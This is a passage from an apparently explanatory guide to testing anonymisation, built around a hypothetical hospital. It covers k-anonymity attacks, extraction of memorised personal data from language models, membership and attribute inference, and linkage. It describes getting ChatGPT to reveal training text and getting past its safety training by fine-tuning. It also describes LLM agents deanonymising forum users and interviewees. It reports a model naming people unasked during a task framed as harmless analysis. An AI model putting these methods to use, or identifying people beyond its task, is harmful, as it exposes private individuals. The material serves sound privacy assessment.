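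Cohen and Nissim reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose the hospital's table contains a group of five women born between 1945 and 1949, from the same two postcode areas and with the same three diagnoses. Software for k-anonymity tries to keep as much detail as it can, so the description of a group is often very specific. Say this one fits one person in a million. The attacker adds a condition that each of the five has a one in five chance of meeting, such as being born in 1948. The probability that exactly one of them meets it is

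5 × (1/5) × (4/5)^4 ≈ 41%

The full description now fits one person in five million, and by chance it would isolate a patient only about 0.2% of the time. The table has raised the attacker's chances about two hundredfold. The No Record Isolation criterion does not detect this increase because it looks for unique rows in the released table, while Cohen and Nissim's test looks for unique people in the original data.

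It is less clear how much this matters legally. The attacker has only a description, and knows neither whom it fits nor whether the guess succeeded. The EDPB's example of the one correctly inferred salary suggests that such a result might not count as effective identification. The review *Anonymization* raises the further difficulty that Cohen and Nissim test a method, whereas the law treats anonymity as a property of particular data, often in a particular context. A table produced by a method that fails their test could still be anonymous, but the hospital could not prove that its table was anonymous just by citing the value of k.

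Aloni Cohen later found an attack that relies less on guessing. Suppose two patients have identical rows in a table with k = 2, and the entry for smoking reads "yes or no" for both. If both smoked or neither did, a program that removes no more detail than necessary would have kept their shared answer, so one must smoke and the other must not. Cohen proved that every method of this kind is vulnerable if it coarsens values along a fixed hierarchy, such as city to country to continent, and never coarsens them more than necessary. As far as Cohen knew, none of the free software packages guarantees that it coarsens values only as much as necessary, so the proof may not cover the tables they produce. The EDPB's draft would deal with such an attack under No Inference, which takes into account information about the anonymisation process.

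Cohen also attacked a real dataset. Harvard and MIT had published records from edX, their online learning platform, after experts following strict US rules on student privacy made them k-anonymous with k = 5. Cohen re-identified only three students, using LinkedIn, but showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits one person's influence on the output, does pass Cohen and Nissim's test.

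### Extracting records from a model

Extraction, the recovery of training examples from a model, is the closest equivalent to finding a unique row. Most research on extraction concerns language models, because their output is text that researchers can compare with the training text. The hospital's readmission model produces only a score, so an attacker would have to reconstruct a record from many scores or from the parameters. But suppose the hospital also trains a language model on its old discharge letters to help doctors draft new ones.

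A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, given the text so far. Training on a letter raises the probability of each token in it, given the tokens before it. If the letter has influenced the parameters strongly enough, the model will reproduce the rest of it when given the opening lines, because that is the most probable continuation.

In the standard test, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes it, the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and counts a success if it produces the other 50 word for word. A hospital that trained a model on its letters can run this test because it has the full text. An outsider may have only part of a letter, or nothing, so an assessor should always note what the attacker started with.

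In an early landmark study, Carlini and colleagues (2021) showed that outsiders could extract hundreds of verbatim passages of training text from OpenAI's language model GPT-2. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that some of this material was rare and sensitive. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used unusual inputs that made ChatGPT stop answering normally and reveal training text, even though its developer had trained it further to behave as a helpful assistant. *Retracing the Past* (2025) adds that they could also get past this safety training by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little more on new data.

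### What recent attacks recovered

The clearest figures from 2026 come from open models that are older and smaller than today's leading commercial ones. Researchers can confirm an extraction only if they have the training data, and the companies behind the leading models do not publish theirs. Books are a partial exception because anyone can check a passage against a printed copy, but extracting a novel reveals little about how well a model retains private individuals' details.

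*Leak It* (2026) reports an attack on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The attacker prompted the model with the text that came just before an email address or telephone number in each of 500 training documents, and collected 32 continuations per document. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the exact address or number after that text and did not produce it after different text. This control excludes addresses so common that the model produces them whatever the prompt.

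The model leaked 64 of the 300 email addresses (21.3%) and 19 of the 200 telephone numbers (9.5%), or 83 of the 500 in total (16.6%). Without the control, the figure for email addresses would have been 26.7%, so about a fifth of the apparent email leaks were not evidence that the model had memorised that document. A smaller version, with 2.8 billion parameters, leaked 64 of the 500.

An attacker can also succeed with no information about anyone. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes 5,000 generic queries to GPT-J-6B, another open model, whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. On average over three runs, the answers contained 374 different email addresses that appear in those emails.

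The researchers had to check each address against the training data, because a model asked for an address almost always produces something that looks like one, whether or not the address exists. Hamburg's authority relied on this difficulty when it argued that attackers cannot tell real matches from invented ones. The argument is fairly weak for email addresses, since an attacker can check one by writing to it. It is stronger for a diagnosis, which a stranger usually has no easy way to check.

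Some recovered addresses may also come more from guesswork than from memorisation. Anyone who knows that a company uses the pattern firstname.lastname can work out Alice Smith's address without a model. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which also uses the Enron emails, therefore includes controlled variants that separate what a model retained about a particular person from what it could infer from the general pattern.

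Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are the newest models with published results. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave these models and some older ones 200 tokens of text that had preceded an email address, telephone number or Twitter handle on an English web page. They then repeated the attack with the text translated into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The translated attacks also recovered personal details, although the models had probably seen only the English originals. The better a model handled several languages, the larger the share of its English leaks that the translated attacks also recovered.

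Meta and Alibaba have not confirmed that they trained on these pages, so Nazare and colleagues infer it from the success of the attacks. Success dropped sharply when the researchers paraphrased the text, even in English, so exact wording seems to matter more than language. At the hospital, someone with a copy of half a discharge letter would be more dangerous than someone who knows roughly what it said.

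All three attacks looked only for contact details, which usually relate to a person, so they do not show what proportion of all the text a model has memorised is personal. Their rates also do not transfer to the hospital, because its letters differ from web pages and its model might be larger or smaller. However, the attacks extracted personal data from ordinary models, so the hospital cannot assume that its own model is safe.

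### Removing duplicates, filtering outputs and unlearning

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so deleting duplicates before training is worth doing, and it takes little effort. But approximate copies can still cause memorisation, according to research summarised in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). Doctors often copy a patient's history from one letter to the next with small changes, so a program that deletes only identical passages would leave most of these copies in place.

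Removing duplicates from the training data also does not protect text that occurs only once. A model could still memorise the only letter about a patient with a rare disease. Researchers call a passage k-eidetically memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. The case k = 1 is the most worrying for privacy. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tests attacks on 1,000 passages that each occur once in the training data.

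Output filters check what a trained model produces. The simplest kind compares the output with the training text and blocks long exact matches. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites evidence that training information can remain recoverable even when a filter prevents exact reproduction. For example, a filter might let through a letter that has a few words changed but contains the same diagnosis. Other filters look for text in the format of an email address or telephone number. They would stop many of the leaks in the studies above, but "the only beekeeper in the village" has no standard format and may identify someone just as well. Filters also help only as long as the hospital keeps the parameter file private.

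Unlearning tries to remove particular content from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. It would be the most useful of the three if it worked reliably, because the hospital could respond to a leak about one patient without discarding the model. However, Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact unlearned in English typically survived, word for word, in Spanish or Chinese. *Sleeping Secrets* concerns a related danger, that later fine-tuning can bring back privacy risks in a model. Both suggest that unlearning may hide information without removing it.

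If the hospital intends to publish a model, retraining it without the patient's records is much safer than unlearning. Retraining is also much more expensive, which is a good reason to look for exposed patients before training starts.

### When an extraction test finds nothing

One successful extraction can show that a model contains a patient's data. A failed attempt shows much less, partly because the outcome depends on how often the tester tries. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce different answers. Suppose the hospital's model would reveal a certain letter in one of every 1,000 answers. A single query would almost certainly miss it, and 32 queries would find it only about 3% of the time. An attacker who made 5,000 queries would find it more than 99% of the time. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* notes that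 most earlier evaluations relied on a single query or always took the most probable next token, which may not reflect how people use deployed models.

Sampling causes a similar problem. If the hospital tests 500 randomly chosen patients and extracts nothing, the true leak rate could still be 0.6%, since a test at that rate would find nothing about one time in twenty. Among 10,000 patients, that is 60 people. The hospital could test everyone, or at least the patients with unusual records, but it would still have tested only the attacks it thought of. *Retracing the Past* describes a method that searches systematically for inputs that make a model emit training text, so the range of attacks is growing.

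The usual test, which checks for verbatim extraction, may also measure the wrong thing. A model that cannot reproduce a patient's letter word for word might still correctly answer a plain question about the patient. According to research cited in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, how much a model memorises verbatim does not necessarily predict whether ordinary questions can extract information from it. An assessor who reads "no verbatim extraction" in a report should therefore check whether the testers also asked the model about the patients directly.

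A negative result is more convincing if the same test can also produce a positive one. Before training, the hospital could add letters about invented patients, called canaries, to the training data, including some once and others many times. It could then try to extract them along with the real letters. If the attack recovers the frequent canaries but not the single ones, the hospital learns roughly how often a letter must be repeated before the attack works. If the attack cannot recover even a canary that appeared fifty times, it may be too weak, and the hospital should try a better one before drawing any conclusion about its patients.

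## Testing for linkage

An assessor can count unique rows using only the hospital's own data, but linkage also depends on records the hospital does not hold. The assessor has to find out which other sources describe the same patients, who can access those sources and how closely they resemble the hospital's data.

### Exact, sparse and robust matching

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) divides matching techniques into exact, sparse and robust. Exact matching looks for identical values in both datasets. Latanya Sweeney used it in 1997 to find the medical data of the Governor of Massachusetts from his postcode, sex and date of birth. Exact matching takes little skill, but one wrong digit in a birth date can prevent a match.

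Sparse matching suits data where each person has only a few of a huge number of possible entries, such as products bought or places visited. Thousands of people may have been to each of four places, but perhaps only Alex has been to all four. An attacker who knows the places from Alex's social media posts can look for the one location record that contains all four.

Robust matching works despite errors and changes over time. A program calculates how similar two records are, often using a measure learned from examples, and picks the closest match. It can match two photographs of the same face, or two sets of texts by the same writer. *Expanding the attack surface* describes such an attack on location and grocery shopping data. The attack's accuracy fell only slowly as the number of people in the dataset grew.

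The hospital has to consider all of these. Exact matching suits sex, year of birth and postcode area, sparse matching suits lists of diagnoses and admission dates, and robust matching suits discharge letters.

### The No Linkage criterion and the re-test

The No Linkage criterion rules out likely matches with a different dataset. The EDPB expects data to pass if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information about the same person. Answers to an opinion survey may qualify if they include no demographic details. Measurements of a bodily state that varies over time and is similar in many patients may also qualify. A list of diagnoses probably would not, because a patient's family doctor and insurer may hold much the same list.

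Adding random errors, or noise, to data is a less dependable way to prevent linkage than it looks. The EDPB warns that it is typically hard to tell whether the errors are large enough, since noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways.

Even if a match does not identify anyone directly, the assessor has to re-test the joined records against all three criteria. This re-test can be harder to pass. If someone joined the hospital's diagnoses to a pharmacy's nameless sales records, each joined record would have more fields than either original, so it would be more likely to be unique and to match a third source.

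An attacker may be able to learn about a person without a one-to-one match. Suppose a woman's details fit five rows in the hospital's table, and four of those five patients have heart failure. Someone who knows she is in the table cannot tell which row is hers, but can be 80% confident that she has heart failure. The EDPB treats this as a form of inference, so a table with no clear matches can still fail the third criterion.

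### Knowing who was a patient

About 50 residents share each combination of sex, birth year and postcode area, so an outsider who matches a unique patient record to one of them at random has about a 1 in 50 chance of being right. A former colleague who knows which of them was a patient can match the record with certainty.

To extend the comparison to patients who are not unique, an assessor can use the measure that Rocher and colleagues call correctness, the average chance of matching a person correctly:

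κ = (1/n) · Σ 1/|S(x)|

Here n is the number of people and S(x) is the group that shares person x's values. If four people share the same values, each has a 25% chance of being matched correctly. The outsider always faces groups of 50, so correctness is 2%. The colleague's groups contain only patients. With 10,000 patients spread evenly, about 5,708 of the 8,000 combinations contain at least one patient, and each of those groups yields one correct match on average. Someone who always knew that the target was a patient would be right about 57% of the time, using the same table and three facts as the outsider.

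The research institute's conclusion that a leak would probably identify nobody depends on this difference. According to the EDPB, the institute's staff had not treated the patients, nobody had kept a list of who was included, and the table did not reveal who they were. A leaked list of study participants would undo that reasoning, and so could a model trained on the same patients' data if it revealed who they were.

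Even an outsider without such knowledge may soon be able to narrow down the 50 candidates. If the outsider learned one more fact that both sources record and that only a tenth of people share, about five would remain.

### The Netflix study

Netflix released film ratings from 500,000 subscribers for a competition, replacing their names with numbers. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* that someone who knew a little about a subscriber could easily find that subscriber's record. Their method compares the known ratings with every record and allows for mistakes in the scores and dates. It gives more weight to films that few people rated, and accepts the best match only if it is clearly ahead of the second best.

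Schneier (2007) reported in *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* that the method could single out 99% of the records using eight ratings and their dates, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Schneier added that deleting some ratings or changing the dates would have made the attack only slightly harder.

The 99% figure assumes that the attacker already has the eight ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested public reviews on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) as a possible source. They tried a few dozen IMDb users and found a strong match for two, both with unusual ratings of less popular films, according to KDnuggets (2007). These matches exposed the two users' apparent political preferences. Some of the other IMDb users may not have been in the Netflix data, but the study is still much stronger evidence that the records were distinctive than that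 a stranger could have named most subscribers.

A few facts that are not unique by themselves can together work as well as an identifier. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, traced this core idea back at least 60 years. A few approximate admission dates and diagnoses might be enough to identify a hospital patient.

### Forecasting matches in a larger population

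Researchers often test matching on a few hundred people. In a larger population, more people resemble the target by chance, so a good result in a small test may not hold up. Rocher and colleagues offer a two-parameter formula for forecasting the decline in accuracy. Entropy measures how much information the attacker's facts carry on average, and tail complexity measures how far the population extends into rare combinations of values. Anyone with at least two measurements from smaller groups can estimate both parameters.

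In their example, a technique correctly matches 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. For a group of 10,000, the formula gives about 21%, whereas another drop of 19 points would give 61%.

Rocher and colleagues checked the formula against 476 measured curves. When they forecast from a tenth of the population, the typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact matching, 3.6 for sparse matching and 10.2 for robust matching. When they forecast from a hundredth, the errors were between 10 and 18 points. The hospital could therefore reasonably test a matching technique on 1,000 patients and forecast the result for all 10,000, but a forecast from 100 patients would be unreliable.

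The techniques also lose effectiveness at very different rates as the number of people grows. A program that recognised authors by their writing became much less effective beyond 100 to 1,000 people. A face recognition program declined so slowly that, according to the formula, it would pick the right person out of everyone on Earth from a single photograph 62% of the time. That forecast extrapolates from a test on a million faces to a population more than 7,000 times larger. When the researchers checked forecasts for robust matching over a thousandfold increase, the typical error was already 23 percentage points, so the 62% is very rough.

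A high forecast based on realistic assumptions is good evidence of a risk, but a low forecast would not show that the hospital's data is safe. Correctness is an average, so some patients may be easy to identify even when it is 5%.

### Language models that match accounts to people

Writing style may be a weak clue to identity when there are many possible authors, but people also reveal where they work, what they studied and what they do at weekends. Language models can extract such details from ordinary text, a task that used to take an investigator hours.

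Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested linkage on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and wrongly named 25, so 90% of its identifications were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

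In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A language model summarised every account, and a search program shortlisted the 100 most similar ones for each profile. One model then chose a candidate from the shortlist, and a stronger one checked the choice and gave a confidence score. At 99% precision, this method matched 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix attack. Adding more candidates reduced the share matched only moderately. At 90% precision, it fell from 68.3% with 1,000 accounts to 55.2% with all 89,000.

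These people had linked their accounts in public, so they were probably easier to find than someone who was trying to hide. The test also guaranteed that everyone had a matching account. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens without that guarantee:

precision = π·T / (π·T + π·M + (1 − π)·F)

Here π is the share of targets who are in the dataset. The attacker matches a share T of these targets to the correct record and a share M to the wrong one. The attacker also wrongly matches a share F of the targets who are not in the dataset. Suppose T is 50%, M is 5% and F is 1%. If the attacker starts with known patients of the hospital (π = 1), precision is about 91%. If the attacker starts with random residents, of whom one in 40 was a patient, precision falls to about 53%.

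Knowing who was a patient therefore helps with approximate matching too. But an attacker without that knowledge can compensate by claiming only the matches they are most confident in. In a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one target in 10,000 was in the dataset, an attacker could still match about 9% of those who were, at 90% precision.

Language models can also do the older kind of matching. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with groups of 1,000 subscribers. When the attacker knew only two ratings, with errors in the scores and dates, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method and 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three did about equally well. The models needed only general instructions in plain language, whereas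 the original method relied on hand-chosen settings.

In another of their tests, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although the task was framed as harmless analysis and nobody had asked for an identity. The EDPB's warning that identification can happen by accident seems well founded. For example, a partner's analyst could ask an AI agent to explain an unusual record and be given the person's name.

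### Interview transcripts

The company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with some details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that AI agents could match scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers. The attack identified six of 24 scientists. Lermen and colleagues then tested their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly.

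Both studies selected interviews that contained good clues. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) ran the earlier attack on all 1,250 transcripts and found 53 (4.2%) that led to a specific person or a small group, such as one paper's coauthors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) verified 43 matches (3.4%) in the same collection. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these figures against a list of the interviewees, so the attacks may have found more people than the researchers could confirm.

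To get around this, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. They had sought attention, so the rate for ordinary patients should be lower. More worrying for the hospital, the models' confidence ratings helped separate right guesses from wrong ones. Of all the names proposed by the six strongest set-ups, 18% to 45% were right. Among those marked as high confidence, 89% to 97% were right, so an attacker could discard the rest.

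Three of the models identified 15% to 28% of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training. In those cases the language model served as the second dataset. An assessor who lists outside sources should therefore include the models an attacker could consult, even when assessing the risk from staff whose computers have no internet connection.

Removing names from the text did not help much. In a sample of interviews that the models had identified, 85.3% could still be identified by at least one model after names and similar terms were masked. The hospital would have to consider all the details in a discharge letter together, including an unusual job or the circumstances of an accident.

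### Embeddings, synthetic records and risk scores

The readmission model contains no rows for anyone to match, but its outputs and those of other models may. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text or record so that similar inputs get similar numbers. The hospital might share one embedding per patient to help a partner find comparable cases, assuming that nobody can read the numbers. Without reading them, an attacker with access to the same embedding model could embed a description of a known person and look for the nearest shared embedding.

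Lermen and colleagues used embeddings in this way for their shortlists, so their results give a rough estimate of the risk. With embeddings alone, they matched 26.3% of the LinkedIn profiles at 90% precision but only 4.4% at 99%. Most of their success at high precision came from having models read the candidates' summaries, which someone with only the embeddings could not do. Embeddings still contain one entry per patient, so the hospital should test them for linkage like any other record-level table.

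Synthetic records come from a model trained on real ones. No row is supposed to belong to a real patient, but a model that has memorised a rare case may reproduce it almost exactly, and that row could then match an outside source. The EDPB covers synthetic data and AI models mainly under No Inference, because both represent correlations in the original data. To look for copies, the hospital could withhold some patients from training and check whether the synthetic rows resemble the training patients more closely than the withheld ones. It should also check the rare cases individually.

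Risk scores can also link datasets. If the hospital publishes a research table with scores to six decimal places, anyone who can run the model and knows a patient's details can calculate that patient's score and look for it in the table. The score then works almost like an ID number. Rounding scores to the nearest five percentage points would remove most of this risk and would probably have little effect on the research.

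### Google's search data

The largest current dispute about linkage in Europe concerns the search data that Alphabet must share with rival search engines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms. The Act requires Alphabet to anonymise any personal data in these records of searches, results and clicks. Draft guidance by the European Commission and EDPB (2025) explains how to do this while keeping the data useful to competitors.

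In May 2026 the EDPB sent the Commission 33 comments on its plan for Alphabet. The EDPB's chair, Talus, wrote that only the data of the person searching has to be anonymous. If Alex searches for Maria's name, Maria's data remains personal, and Alphabet and the rival must each comply with the GDPR when handling it. The EDPB also asked the Commission to make clear that technical changes to the data come first and that contracts deal only with the remaining risk. It was concerned that AI chatbots among the recipients could affect how the data is reused and how easily someone could re-identify users.

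The Commission's final order of 16 July included some of the requests. Rijo reported that the order requires Alphabet to delete timestamps and to distinguish only three types of device. The published accounts do not mention the noise that the EDPB had suggested adding to click data. The EDPB's own guidelines are cautious about this measure.

Peter Craddock, a data protection lawyer in Brussels, objected that the letter conflicts with the anonymisation guidelines the EDPB adopted two months later. He questioned both whose data has to be anonymous and which measures are enough. *Anonymisation, Two Ways* similarly objects to treating altered individual records combined with contractual promises as anonymous, which it calls a "privacy fiction".

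The two documents treat contracts more similarly than Craddock suggests. In both, the EDPB allows contracts only as a supplement to technical measures. The letter also relies on contract terms that are harder to revise or ignore than a private agreement between two hospitals, because a binding Commission order obliges Alphabet to impose them. The objection is stronger on whether the technical measures do enough before contracts supplement them, because the EDPB itself called the click data highly unique.

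The EDPB also faces an awkward question about whose data must be anonymous. Its guidelines require a dataset to be safe for everyone in it. If search data still identifies Maria, the whole dataset is personal data, however well Alphabet has protected Alex, unless the recipient handles its parts separately.

There is little agreement about the risk. Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google scientist and leading researcher on differential privacy, said the proposed anonymisation could be broken in less than two hours, as reported in The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU*. Google has an obvious interest in keeping the data, and his warning concerned the proposal rather than the final order. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* argues, by contrast, that a unique search record does not necessarily identify anyone.

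The best experimental evidence comes from search logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An AI agent with web access identified the people behind ten of them, and the researchers confirmed each identification against public sources. They chose histories that looked promising, so the result does not mean that a quarter of all users are identifiable.

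The agent typically identified a person by combining searches about a profession, local institutions and particular venues until only one person fitted. No single search was enough. The risk in Google's data therefore depends heavily on whether a recipient can tell that several searches came from the same user.

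## Testing for inference about people in the training data

An attacker who knows that someone was a patient at a hospital can link records to that person far more reliably than one who does not. The attacker can learn this from a model the hospital trained on patient records, because such a model often behaves slightly differently on people whose records were in the training data. Attackers can use the difference to infer whether a person's records were included, and sometimes to infer a diagnosis as well. Testing for this is difficult because testers must separate what the model reveals about one patient from what it has learned about patients in general.

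### How an attacker infers membership

Suppose an attacker knows Alex's age, postcode area and diagnoses, and knows that Alex was readmitted to a hospital last spring, but not to which one. The attacker enters Alex's details into the model and receives a probability of readmission. The attacker then compares this probability with what happened to calculate the loss, the measure of error that the hospital minimised during training. Training lowers the loss on members, the people in the training data, so a low loss is some evidence that Alex is one of them. The simplest attack treats everyone with a loss below some threshold as a member.

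Inferring from a low loss alone that a patient was in the training data produces many mistakes, because the loss also depends on how predictable the patient is. An 85-year-old with advanced heart failure might have a low loss in any readmission model, including one from another country. The attacker needs to know whether the loss on Alex is lower than it would have been if the hospital had left Alex out of the training data.

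In 2017, Shokri and colleagues found a way to estimate whether a record such as Alex's was in a model's training data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) briefly describes it. The attacker trains several imitations of the target model, called shadow models, and knows which records went into each. A separate program learns from the shadow models' outputs to distinguish records that were in the training data from those that were not. The attacker then gives that program the target model's output for Alex.

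A later method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), makes the comparison separately for each person. The attacker trains many reference models, some with Alex's record and some without, and notes the loss on Alex in each. Suppose the losses follow a bell curve around 0.4 with Alex's record and around 0.9 without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the hospital's model has a loss of 0.45 on Alex, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

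exp( [(0.45 − 0.9)² − (0.45 − 0.4)²] / (2 × 0.2²) ) = e^2.5 ≈ 12

A loss of 0.45 is therefore about 12 times as likely if Alex was in the training data as if Alex was not. For a patient with a common illness, the two curves would almost coincide, so the ratio would be close to 1.

### How many accusations are right

Testers describe an attack by its true-positive rate, the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. A ratio of 12 between these rates does not by itself mean the odds are 12 to 1 that Alex was a patient, because the odds also depend on how likely that was before the attack.

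Suppose an attack on the hospital's model flags 10% of the patients in its training data at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the attacker runs it on all 400,000 residents of the city. It flags 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, but also 3,900 of the 390,000 other people. Only 1,000 of the 4,900 flags, or about 20%, are right, compared with 2.5% if the attacker picked residents at random.

The same attack is much more dangerous if the attacker can narrow down the candidates. An insurer might have a list of people who were in one of the city's two hospitals last year. If half of them were patients at this hospital, the attack would flag ten people correctly for every one it flagged wrongly, so 91% of its flags would be right.

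Many studies instead report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) warn in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that when members are a tiny fraction of the candidates, an attack with a high AUC may still produce mostly false alarms.

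A low AUC can be just as misleading. An attack that recognised 100 of the 10,000 patients with certainty and guessed about the rest would have an AUC of only 0.505. An assessor who is given only an AUC should therefore ask for the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or less.

### Results on language models

Most of the recent studies test attacks on language models, so they are more relevant to the hospital's discharge-letter model than to its readmission model. These attacks have had limited success against pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model typically processes a huge collection of text once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA on this stage. With models of up to about a billion parameters, the AUC stayed below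 0.7 under normal training conditions.

In one test, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores were in the training data. Half of all the candidate texts were in the training data, so a high score was useful evidence but well short of proof. An attacker working through the whole city with evidence of the same strength would be right about 6% of the time. In another experiment, repeated passes through the data strengthened the attack, raising the AUC from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

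Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 texts. Even the most exposed text would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction. A hospital that finds nothing in an extraction test therefore still has to test for membership inference.

The hospital would probably fine-tune an existing model on its letters over several passes, which tends to leave clearer traces of them. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can see the loss on each token in both the fine-tuned model and the original. Averaging the differences over a whole letter works poorly because fine-tuning makes common medical terms much easier to predict, even in letters the hospital did not train on. These large changes obscure the small ones that reveal membership.

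Chen and colleagues instead compare the two models over short stretches of text and count how many suggest membership. On average over 11 datasets, their attack flagged 14.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack. The 10% in the hospital example is therefore realistic for a fine-tuned model.

Attack results vary greatly between datasets, even within medicine. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports results for several existing attacks on three small models fine-tuned on medical text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none flagged more than 4.6% of the members of one dataset, while the best flagged 41% of the members of another. The hospital therefore has to test its own model, because a reassuring result on someone else's medical data is weak evidence that its own model is safe.

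Membership inference can also work on commercial models that return only text. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) repeatedly asked models for the next word of a passage and estimated word probabilities from the answers. They flagged an average of 42.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 5% on three 2025 models, GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku.

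That figure may be too high. Niu and colleagues used 120 members and 120 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 5% means six non-members wrongly flagged as members. Earlier versions of their benchmark also took members from old Wikipedia text and non-members from recent text, so an attack could succeed partly by recognising newer text. The version they used may have the same weakness.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. With members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality, the best AUC was 0.68. Using mismatched groups changed the AUCs of individual attacks by up to 0.42, in either direction.

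Even with matched groups, the attacks' success varied greatly with the type of text. The more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on specially written maths problems, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Discharge letters, like those problems, follow a set format, so the hospital should not assume that they are as hard to detect in the training data as ordinary web pages.

The hospital can avoid mismatched groups by withholding a random set of patients before training. With 1,000 withheld patients, a false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to ten people, about the minimum for a usable estimate. The hospital should also check whether a program can tell the two groups apart without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites research in which such "blind" methods beat published attacks on the same benchmarks. If a blind method works on the hospital's groups, they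 differ in some way that reveals membership without the model.

### Guessing a missing attribute

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a person's record and tries to infer the rest. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces the idea to a study of a model that calculated doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. An attacker who knew a patient's predicted dose and background could use the model to infer the patient's sensitive genetic markers.

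Fredrikson and colleagues described a similar attack in 2015, and an attacker could adapt it to the readmission model. Suppose the attacker knows everything about Alex except whether Alex has diabetes. The attacker enters the record twice, once with diabetes and once without, and the model returns readmission risks of 60% and 30%. About 30% of similar people have diabetes, and the attacker knows that Alex was readmitted. The probability that Alex has diabetes is then

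(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 46%

The attacker's estimate has risen from 30% to 46%, but Alex's record may not have contributed to the increase. The same calculation would work for Maria, who was never a patient at the hospital, because it uses only the general connection between diabetes and readmission.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) found that most published attacks work this way. It compared the attacks with imputation, which fills gaps in a record using statistics about other people and does not need the model. On a large set of Texas hospital records, imputation predicted ethnicity correctly 72% of the time, no better than guessing the most common group for everyone. The best attack that could only query the model reached 74%, and three others reached between 58% and 64%.

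Access to the model helped more when the attacker knew little about the population. In another test, each attacker chose the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic.

| Method | Share right with data on 5,000 other people | Share right with data on 50 other people |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 24% |
| Queries to the model | 60% | 33% |
| Inspection of the model's internal values | 64% | 50% |

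The attackers had data on only 50 people, so they were using the model largely as a source of statistics about the population. Jayaraman and Evans also found that inspecting the model's internal values could reliably identify some patients whom imputation missed, which is another reason for the hospital to hesitate before publishing the model's parameters.

Testing whether a particular value was in the training text comes closer to leaking information about one person. *EL-MIA* (2025) applies membership inference to single details, such as a person's height or city. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the best attacks flagged about 13% to 16% of the true values at a false-positive rate of 5%. Someone who wanted Alex's diagnosis could run such a test on each plausible illness, although each extra candidate would increase the chance of a false positive.

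### Reconstructing a face from a model

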